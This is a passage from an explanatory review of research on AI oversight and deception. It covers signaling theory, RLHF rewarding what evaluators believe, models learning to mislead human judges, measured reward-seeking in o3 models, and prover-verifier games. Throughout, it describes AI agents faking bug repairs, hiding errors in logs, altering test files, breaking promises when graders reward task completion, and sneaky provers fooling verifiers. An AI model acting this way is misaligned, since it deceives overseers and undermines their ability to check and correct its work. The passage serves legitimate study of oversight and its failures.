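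This crude report removes about 63% of the overseer's average squared error. If the agent wanted an overestimate of 0.25 or more, she could learn nothing from a report that the agent could send without effort or penalty. Sobel and Crawford show that, under some further assumptions, both sides expect to do better with the most detailed set of ranges available, as judged before the sender learns the facts, and that the receiver does better when the two sides' interests are closer. An overseer might therefore get a truthful answer to "is this mostly done?" from an agent whose percentage estimates she should ignore.

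The pretending agent in the coding example lacks even this partial overlap. Like the repairing agent, it wants the overseer to believe as strongly as possible that it is making a repair, whatever the truth is. Neither agent would choose a message that lowered her belief if sending it had no other consequences for the agent, so she can't use such messages to tell them apart.

### Signals that are costly to fake

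A *costly signal* is harder or more expensive to send for an agent it doesn't accurately describe. The standard model comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which employers can't observe applicants' productivity but can see their education. In a simple example, half the workers produce 1 unit and the other half produce 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

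A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − y*, so he won't get it if y* is more than 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, so he will get it if y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive here. The signal works because education costs the less productive workers more. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Similarly, a very long report doesn't help an overseer tell two coding agents apart if both could write it equally easily.

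The overseer's own test works in much the same way. The repairing agent has already fixed the bug, so it can pass without further work. The gaming agent would have to write code that passes whatever test she might choose, and it may be easier to fix the bug. But this depends on her keeping her choice secret. If the gaming agent can predict her test half the time and prepare for it, it passes 55% of the time, and a pass raises the probability of repair to only 0.65. If it can always predict the test, a pass leaves the probability at 0.50.

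Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke propose in *Reasoning about knowledge in lie production* that people who want to tell a believable lie consider what private information the listener may have. An agent with a good model of its observer would do the same. The overseer's advantage is that she might check many things, and the agent would have to prepare for all of them.

Costly signals can also be wasteful. In Spence's example, with half the workers in each group, all of them would prefer a market without signaling, where each would earn the average of 1.5. With signaling, the less productive workers earn 1, and the more productive ones are left with less than 1.5 after paying for their education. Similarly, an overseer who demands elaborate proof of every small change could waste more of an honest agent's effort than the proof is worth.

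Spence also notes that a signal can be informative for one kind of job and not for another, because how hard it is to produce may be related to one ability and not to others. The overseer's test shows that the code works on an input the agent didn't expect. It can't reveal a further aim, such as one that she could only assign to a catch-all category. A very capable gaming agent might also find it easy to write a fake that passes nearly any test, and the gap in difficulty between it and an honest agent would shrink. But a fake that handles every input correctly is a repair, so a capable agent is less of a threat than it may seem when the question is only whether the code works.

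Sometimes an agent can withhold information but can't falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this as the main alternative to cheap talk in the theoretical literature. For example, an agent might be unable to edit a log but able to choose which parts to show. If it shows nothing, the overseer can infer that the record is probably unfavorable, because an agent with a favorable record would normally show it. But as with the cartoon animals that didn't know about the other toy, she can infer this only if the agent knew it could show her the record.

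### Observers who expect lies

If an overseer has to judge a signal she can't check, she needs a model of a speaker who might be lying, instead of the honest speaker in the Rational Speech Act model. In *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022) built such a model and tested it with a simple game.

The sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many are red. In one version, if the receiver accepts the report, the sender earns a point for each red marble reported and the receiver earns a point for each blue one. If the receiver correctly calls the report a lie, she gains five points and the sender loses five. If she wrongly calls it a lie, both earn what they would have if she had accepted it, except that she loses five points.

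Both players choose by estimating what the other will do. The receiver considers how common each true number is, how likely a sender with that number would be to make this report, and what she stands to gain or lose. The sender weighs the reward for each possible report against the chance of being caught, since a larger lie brings a larger reward but is less believable.

The payoffs alone can make it worth challenging a report that is probably true. To win by as many points as possible, as participants tried to do, a receiver should challenge a report of seven red marbles once she thinks it has more than a 26% chance of being a lie. For a report of three, the threshold is 45%. Small lies are safer for the sender partly because they are less worth challenging. How suspicious an overseer should be before she investigates likewise depends on how much harm it would do to approve a fake or reject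 a real repair.

In the first experiment, 212 students played 100 rounds against a computer that they believed was another person. When red marbles earned them points, each additional red marble they drew reduced their odds of lying by about a quarter. The students also changed the size of their lies, and which reports they challenged, depending on how common red marbles were in the box. In a second experiment, participants fitted their lies to what the receiver believed about the box, even when they knew that belief was false. Simple rules, such as adding a little to the truth, don't predict this behavior, which shows that people who lie are using an observer model.

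In this model, a liar reasons about a detector who reasons about a liar, and so on. Oey and colleagues point out that this reasoning settles on an answer when two people share a goal, but may cycle without settling when their goals conflict, because each new guess about the other gives a reason to change strategy. They therefore assume that each player considers opponents who reason to various depths, with very deep reasoning less likely. This yields a definite prediction, but the prediction depends on how deeply the typical opponent is assumed to reason. They set that depth by fitting the model to human behavior, and we have no reason to think it would suit an AI agent.

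Work they review suggests that people lie less when others can verify the truth. People generally prefer to mislead without lying outright, but say something uninformative when the listener is suspicious. Similarly, the ambiguous path gained an advantage over the decoy once people had learned to expect deception. An overseer who becomes warier may therefore get fewer false signals, but also fewer useful ones.

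Reading deceptive behavior seems to be harder than producing it. In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues asked 100 people to draw a path for someone fetching a snack from a shared kitchen. Half of them were helping a thief who would drop crumbs somewhere on the way back and didn't want to be caught. Their paths were about two tiles longer on average than the others', with detours around the kitchen so that the crumbs might fall somewhere less incriminating. A model that weighs the length of a path against the chance of being accused reproduced this pattern.

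Another 100 people saw the crumbs and judged which of two suspects had taken the snack. Those warned about a thief covering his tracks gave less certain answers, by about 10 points on a scale where 50 meant complete certainty. Being less certain is reasonable, since a careful thief leaves weaker evidence, but they showed little sign of working out what such a thief would do. A simple rule based on distances predicted their answers better than the model that simulated a deceptive suspect. The researchers chose where to put the crumbs, so the experiment can't show whether the warning made people more accurate. It does suggest that telling overseers an agent may be deceptive would mainly make them less sure, and that they would still need better evidence.

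A listener who allows for lies also needs to find out sometimes whether the speaker told the truth. In Spence's model, employers learn how productive a worker is after they hire him, and revise what they infer from education. An overseer who never learns which approved patches were real repairs can't estimate how often gaming agents pretend, so she could keep believing that added tests are a good sign even if they aren't.

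### When shared goals are a reasonable assumption

Suspicion of an agent's signals may seem excessive for ordinary work. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* notes that most earlier research on legible motion assumes cooperative observers, whose objectives are compatible with the agent's goals, so the agent benefits from revealing its intentions early. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that fetches cups for a tea order and for many deployed software agents. Developers build these agents to do what users ask, and on most tasks an agent has nothing to gain from giving a false impression.

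Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a slow function faster. The agent could store earlier results for reuse or rewrite the underlying method, and she wants to know early which it is doing. If the agent has no reason to hide this, she can read its first edit pragmatically, without discounting what it signals. If she treated the edit as a possible trick, she would lose time and information. An agent may be reliable about which file it intends to change next even if it can't be trusted about whether it gamed a test.

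The assumption that an agent and its overseer share interests is weaker when the overseer is checking for something the agent would want to hide. The coding agents that passed impossible tests did so without doing what the developer wanted, so their interests already conflicted with the developer's on that point. Training can create such a conflict unintentionally, for example by rewarding an agent for what its evaluator believes.

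A low rate of gaming doesn't make the agent's signal any more informative either. Suppose 95% of a developer's agents repair the bug and the other 5% game the test and pretend to have repaired it. When she sees an added test, she should put the probability of a real repair at 0.95, the same as before she looked, because repairing and gaming agents add the test equally often. If she approved 1,000 patches on this basis, she would let through about 50 fakes. Running her own unpredictable test would reduce that to about five.

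## What happens when training rewards what the overseer believes?

The coding agent that added a test to look honest had an observer model and a reason to use it. Training can produce the same misleading behavior in an agent that has neither. If people reward work that looks good, training will strengthen habits that make an agent's work look better than it is, whether or not the agent represents anyone's beliefs.

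Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. An overseer who supplies the comparisons acts as an *evaluator*, and her opinion of the agent's work influences how it does later work.

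An agent's reports may sometimes leave out an error by accident. If an evaluator who can't see the error scores these reports higher, the agent comes to leave out errors more often. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, defines deception by its effects so that the definition can cover unintended behavior. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver acts sensibly on a belief that differs from the signaler's own, and the signaler benefits. But this assumes that the signaler has something like a belief. Comparing the evaluator's belief with the facts instead would avoid that assumption.

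### How good a run looks and how good it is

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a definition of this kind. (One of them is Anca Dragan, who also helped develop the legibility score for robot arms.) They start from the usual model of an evaluator who sees everything. A run of the agent, s, has a return G(s), which is its total value to her. She is more likely to prefer the better of two runs the more they differ:

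P(prefers s to s′) = σ(β · [G(s) − G(s′)])

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and β controls how reliably she picks the better run. With enough comparisons, a developer can work out every run's return up to a constant, which is enough to find the best behavior.

Now suppose that she sees only part of the run, such as a log file. Let o(s) be what she sees of run s, and let B(s′ | o(s)) be the probability she then gives to each run s′ that might have produced it. She judges the run by its expected return under that belief:

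G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

The standard algorithm treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it recovers G_obs and trains the agent to maximize it, although she cares about G. The difference between G_obs and G for a run is her *overestimation error* when G_obs is higher and her *underestimation error* when it is lower.

Lang and colleagues average these errors over the runs that an agent's policy produces and compare the policy with a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the reference and the evaluator overestimates it more. It shows *overjustification* if the evaluator underestimates it less than the reference but its actual performance is worse. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor going over last week's work. The advisor is better informed, but the two have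 no time left to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem compares a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best to the evaluator with one that looks best but isn't. The second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first. The proof uses the fact that the amount by which a policy looks better than it is equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. This amount must be larger for the second policy, which looks better than the first but is worse. So the second policy must have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, less underestimation, which is overjustification, or both.

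The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that the evaluator chooses according to the formula above, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy that looks best. Real evaluators are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the practical problems to be at least as bad. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator's belief stays fixed while the agent changes. If she knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly, she would judge its average performance correctly even without seeing anything, like the overseer who allowed for pretenders. But people who compare outputs during training can't know what policy their choices will produce.

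### Hidden errors and long logs

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs software in a user's terminal while the evaluator reads only the log. In the first example, the agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that depends on them. The drivers are worth 1 point. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails, with equal probability. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, which subtracts another point if the installation fails.

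If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, either the agent stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or it hid a failure, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. An evaluator who considers these equally likely values the log at −2. She values a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises her estimate by 2 points, even though it lowers the actual value by 1.

In the second example, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Installing Python is worth 1 point. NumPy adds 5 if it works and subtracts 1 if it fails, again with even odds. By default the log records only errors, so a log with no errors can mean either success or no attempt. The agent can also produce a long log that proves the installation worked, but this subtracts 1 point because the evaluator dislikes reading it. She is skeptical and gives success a probability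 of only 0.1 when the default log shows no errors.

| Example | What the agent does | True value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | Installs it and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| | Installs it and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| | Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| NumPy | Installs it with the default log | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| | Installs it with the long log | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| | Stops after Python | 1.0 | 1.5 |

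Training selects hidden errors in the first example, which is deceptive inflation, and the long log in the second, which is overjustification.

The agent that hides errors exploits what readers infer when a log reports no failure. They normally assume that any failure would have been logged, much as a listener expects a speaker to mention anything important. That assumption is reasonable as long as agents log their errors, but training on it produces an agent that doesn't. Hiding errors stops increasing the agent's reward only when the evaluator gives a hidden failure a probability above 5/6, because she then rates a log with no reported failure below one with a visible failure. A moderately suspicious evaluator who puts the probability at 80% would still reward concealment. Once the agent has learned to hide errors, all such logs conceal a failure, so the correct probability is 100%.

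More suspicion can also do harm. If CUDA had only a 10% chance of working, the agent should stop after the drivers and take its 1 point. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure would value stopping at −4.4. Training would then select an open attempt at the installation, worth −2.5 on average, only because stopping would look like concealment.

In the NumPy example, no level of trust in a silent log leads to the best behavior. If the evaluator gives success a probability above 0.3 when the log is silent, training selects an agent that stops after installing Python. This is because an agent that also tries to install NumPy with the default log gets a silent log only half the time and an error the other half, whereas an agent that stops after Python always gets a silent log. If the evaluator's probability is 0.9, she values stopping after Python at 5.5 points, although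 it is worth only 1.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training small simulated agents on an artificial evaluator's choices. The agents switched behavior at the calculated thresholds, except in four settings in the NumPy example. The simulations confirm the mathematics, but they included no human evaluators.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

If developers knew what an evaluator thought she was seeing, they could treat her feedback as a judgment of that. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped it. Had the developers known this, they could have inferred that the evaluators valued grasping, and rewarded the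 hand for real grasps.

The earlier model gave the evaluator a probability for every possible run, which nobody could hold in mind for a long task. Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball." The true return and the feedback then become

True return of a run = Σ (how far each feature is present) · (its value)

Feedback on an observation = Σ (how far she believes each feature is present) · (its value)

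The values are the same in both lines, so a developer who knows the evaluator's beliefs can solve the second line for them and use them in the first.

Sometimes the second line has more than one solution. Suppose that after watching a video she gives grasping a probability of 0.8 and hovering in front of the ball 0.2, and scores the video 0.8. Grasping could be worth 1 and hovering 0, but grasping worth 0 and hovering worth 4 would give the same score. A developer who adopted the second solution would train the hand to hover. If she also saw the hand hovering from the side and scored that view 0, the developer could infer that hovering is worth 0 and grasping 1. In general, the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs vary enough across the available observations to separate every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré call such a belief model *complete*.

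The CUDA example has this kind of ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors, so the feedback determines only an average value for the two cases. In simulations by Lang and colleagues, an algorithm given the evaluator's exact beliefs still learned to hide errors in one of four settings. It found the best behavior in the other three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

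This remedy requires a developer to know what the evaluator saw, which features she cares about, and how strongly she believed each was present. The developer must also know to what extent each feature was actually present in the run, which is much of what oversight is supposed to find out. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred values, but their proof covers only cases with no ambiguity.

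Since nobody can list an evaluator's features exactly, Lang and Forré also show when a substitute is good enough. It must be complete and able to represent every set of values and feedback that the evaluator's real beliefs allow. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, provided that a linear translation can turn these into human concepts. The proposal is preliminary and has not been tested experimentally. A developer would also have to fit the substitute to each evaluator and keep it up to date, because Mayn found that interpretations differ between people and change. An agent with access to the substitute could use it to find which false impressions would win approval.

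### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether approval diverges from correctness when people judge a model's output. They used small models from 2023, with about seven billion parameters, so the results are best treated as evidence about models of that time. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and could consult the passage. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run their own tests. The researchers had reliable answers to all the questions and an average of 34 tests for each program, so they knew when the evaluators were wrong.

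For the reading task, training used two reward models in place of the evaluators. One was trained on judgments of similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, training rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests for each program. New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

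| Training | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they weren't making less effort. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

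Their faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on tests. Some of these programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's attempt passed 58.3% and was easier to recognize as faulty. In the coding example, the overseer's own test was the best evidence, but only if the agent could not predict it. These models had apparently learned what sort of test people write, though there was no sign that they had planned to deceive anyone.

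Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was ordinary training, and they give the details in a post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. The code for the reading task cut passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to 482, so in most cases the model's input lacked the information needed to identify the right answer. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. In the critics' rerun, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

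When the critics supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, reward and accuracy rose together. They tried this only with the general reward and did not repeat the human study. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy dropped considerably, but training no longer lowered it, so the cuts can't fully explain the original result. In the programming task, about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off at the end because they were too long. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task.

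Wen's team replied that many training pipelines shorten their inputs, and that they withheld the passage to imitate evaluators who have no time to check long articles. That is a reasonable defense of the experiment, but the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither choice. The human results still show that people accepted more wrong outputs from these models after training, though we can infer little about well-run training from the size of the effect. The reading task is perhaps most useful as an unplanned demonstration of Lang's theory, since a reward model that can't see the passage can judge an answer only by how convincing its argument sounds.

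### Models that aim at the grader

The models in Wen's experiment may not have represented that anyone was judging them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for models that do. They call the process that scores a model's output its *grader*. A grader may be a reward model in training, a test script, or a monitor that watches the model in use. *Reward-seeking* is the degree to which a model represents its grader and is guided by its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model therefore has an observer model, with the grader as the observer.

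*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure from a model's behavior, because a model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The overseer in the coding example had this problem when the gaming agent added the same test as the repairing agent. The researchers also couldn't just state a new grader preference in the prompt, since models sometimes recognize such a statement as a test and adjust their behavior.

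They therefore changed the models' beliefs by further training. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. For the other, they said the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model obeying. The measure is the difference between the copies:

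Gap = rate of single quotes when the grader wants them − rate when the leadership wants them

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader. The grader and users need to have conflicting preferences in this test, because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might infer that users share it and write single quotes to please users. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to favor the grader, one to favor users and one to favor the leadership. The gaps mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to favor users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

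They applied the method to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. Over the run, the average gap between the grader and each alternative (users, the leadership and an invented European law) grew in the grader's favor. The gaps among those alternatives changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on short programming problems but mixed on two other sets of tasks.

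A further experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but then couldn't finish its task without the tool. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
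| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the first set of documents did not make it dishonest. The second set made it keep its promise. Its honesty depended heavily on whether it thought the grader would reward honesty, and the same pattern appeared in a task that pressured it to falsify reports. An overseer who saw this model keep its promises in tests would learn little about what it would do elsewhere.

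Training a model to cheat on tests also increased reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models that had learned to alter the test files for their coding tasks. In one, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned altering test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to alter them.

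The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. The documents might also have changed the models in ways nobody measured, though such changes would explain the trend only if they affected late versions more than early ones. A gap also doesn't show why a model cares about the grader. The model may want approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks.

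### Rewarding accuracy instead of approval

The honest agents in the earlier models also earned rewards for what an observer believed, but only when the belief was true. RLHF rewards an agent when the evaluator believes something good. As long as the truth is good, the two rewards favor the same behavior.

If training rewards the overseer's belief that the agent made a repair, the gaming agent should add the second test, as a repairing agent would. If training rewards an accurate belief about what the agent did, the gaming agent should leave the test out, like the candid gaming agent in the earlier example.

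Training can't reward accuracy alone, though. In the terminal example, an agent that tries to install CUDA without the drivers always fails, but if it logs the failure, the evaluator judges its performance with perfect accuracy. A developer could instead reward the true return minus some weight times the evaluator's average error. Open logging then beats hidden errors at any weight. For NumPy, the long log beats the default log once the weight exceeds about 0.22, although Lang and colleagues would class this as overjustification. Their definition assumes that the return includes everything the evaluator values. If the evaluator has to decide what to do next, and the return doesn't count the value to her of knowing whether NumPy is installed, the long log may be worth the lower return.

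There is some evidence that rewarding correct answers helps. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. But the researchers could do this only because they already had the answers. Scoring an evaluator's accuracy requires someone to find out what really happened, which is harder than collecting her approval.

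Developers could fully investigate a random sample of patches. Suppose an approved patch earns 1 point, an admitted failure earns nothing, and a fake exposed by an investigation loses 9. If developers investigate one patch in ten and always recognize a fake, pretending earns 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 9 = 0 on average, no more than admitting failure. If they investigated fewer patches or sometimes missed a fake, training would again favor pretending. The sample also has to be unpredictable to the agent. The late version of o3 kept its promises when it believed the grader wanted honesty. If a similar model could tell which patches developers would investigate, it might learn to be honest only about those.

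## Can language models be trained to give answers that people can check?

School mathematics provides the most direct test of training a language model to write for an observer. Developers already have the correct answers, so they can train the model and then measure how often the observer judges its answers correctly.

Someone reading a solution wants to know whether it is correct, whereas someone watching the arm in the robot experiments wants to know which bottle it is reaching for. The main experiment is in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024). They cite the 2013 robot paper by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa in a single sentence, as an example of what "legibility" means in robotics, and use neither its score nor its observer model. They call a solution legible if a reader can verify it. Calling such solutions *checkable* distinguishes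 the two meanings.

### A game with a prover that cheats

Kirchner and colleagues trained two models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems. The *prover* writes solutions, and the *verifier*, which used about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, estimates whether each solution is correct. The researchers wanted the verifier to accept the prover's correct solutions and reject every wrong one, including those written to fool it. The verifier is an observer model because it stands in for a human reader, but it learns from examples instead of following a fixed formula.

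Training runs in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct, so that it learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning while the verifier stays fixed, giving the prover one of two roles at random. A *helpful* prover should convince the verifier of a correct answer, and a *sneaky* prover should convince it of a wrong one.
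3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, including the wrong ones that fooled it, and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The reward depends on how convincing the verifier rates a solution compared with the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The table shows the rule that worked best, applied to a solution that scores 1.5 points above the average.

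| Role | Answer | Verifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Correct | 1.5 above average | +1.5 |
| Helpful | Wrong | 1.5 above average | −1.5 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | 1.5 above average | +1.5 |
| Sneaky | Correct | 1.5 above average | −1.5 |
| Either | Either | Average or below | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore loses a point for a correct solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing. This encourages solutions that a weaker reader can follow, but it probably also reduces the number of correct answers.

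Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far the robot could exaggerate because their model of the observer was unreliable. In this game, the sneaky prover searches for the verifier's mistakes, and the next round of training corrects them. Kirchner and colleagues analyze an idealized version, which real training only approximates, where a prover can produce any solution. They prove that this version has a stable outcome exactly when correct solutions can convince the verifier and wrong ones cannot.

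Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. In one late example, two roommates have to paint 1,150 square feet and split the cost. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. The rest of its reasoning follows correctly from that number, so it rounds up to four gallons and charges each roommate $100. They actually need three gallons and owe $75 each.

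When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not get harder to fool, and the prover solved problems well but explained them badly. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed either problem.

### What happened to the human judges

Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions, giving them 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The contractors made 15,983 judgments on an even mix of correct and wrong solutions.

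For comparison, the researchers had also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It solved the most problems, but its solutions grew longer because it worked through each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that people took longer to check these highly optimized solutions than less optimized ones and made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the prover often got wrong, where readers most need to notice mistakes.

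With the helpful prover from the game, judges became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they did about as well as with the original model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems than that model. But the game produced only half the performance gain of training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracy as 60% for the prover trained in the game and 80% for the one trained for correctness alone.

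These results date from when strong models still struggled with grade-school problems, so we can infer little from them about how much accuracy current models would lose by being trained for readability. The comparison may also overstate the loss. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more readable, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. The finding that training against a small model also helped people is more durable, and it surprised the researchers.

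The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. In a pilot study, ten people had a minute to judge each of the sneaky prover's solutions, and their accuracy fell over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may explain the drop. Still, training rewarded the sneaky prover for subtler errors, and people probably did find these harder to spot.

The researchers also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, whether or not the answer was correct. With many of the verifiers, the prover learned to convince them with wrong answers, until it solved fewer than 20% of its training problems. In the same pilot, people's judgments did not improve significantly. The models that Wen and colleagues trained for human approval were also rewarded for convincing their judges, even when the answers were wrong.

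### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model could solve a problem first and then write out a clear solution, as a person might work on scrap paper before writing a clean proof. Kim and Lee tried this. They first trained a *solver* only to get the right answer, and then trained a *translator* to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier without changing the answers. Their setup again included a sneaky translator, whose role was to pass off wrong answers as correct.

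| Model | Correct answers on test problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator removed nearly all of the tax. However, Kim and Lee note that their ordinary game did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain its poor score. They showed that the translator preserved accuracy in small, old models, but they did not test on people whether it made the solutions easier to check.

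When the solver and the translator are separate, the translator's proof may show a reader that the answer is correct, but the solver didn't use that proof to find it.

### Can a weaker model use a stronger model's reasoning?

Prover-verifier games train models to write solutions that can be checked. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) examines how well existing models do this without such training. The researchers collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles.

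They give a much weaker model the first few steps of the reasoning and let it finish the problem, then repeat this with more and more of the steps. The *transfer utility* is the share of these attempts that reach the right answer. It is about 0.5 if the weaker model succeeds from the halfway point on, and close to zero if it succeeds only when the last line gives the answer away. The main tests used two weaker models, with about 1 and 4 billion parameters, and the 12 reasoning models ranked very similarly with either one.

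| Reasoning model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and describes the best-performing models as ranking lowest in transfer utility. This is true of the two GPT-OSS models but not of Kimi-K2-Thinking or DeepSeek-R1, which tie for third in accuracy. The correlation calculated from the overall rankings of all 12 models is only about −0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. Transfer utility correlates much more strongly with the length of a model's reasoning (0.68), perhaps because concise models skip steps that a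 weaker reader needs. Grice's maxim of Quantity has the same difficulty, because how much a speaker should say depends on what the listener can work out for herself.

Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether a piece of reasoning was correct. In mathematics, the judges raised far fewer false alarms and caught somewhat more errors when the reasoning came from a model with high transfer utility. The correlation between transfer utility and the share of the judges' warnings that were justified was about 0.9. On the logic puzzles, the judges raised fewer false alarms but caught no more errors. In science, where a reader can't make up for missing facts by following the argument closely, the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for length.

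Transfer utility does not account for deception. The researchers measured it only on reasoning that led to correct answers, so it shows how much a cooperative text helps a weaker reader but not how well that reader would resist a misleading one. They also didn't test human readers.

### Does written reasoning show why a model gave its answer?

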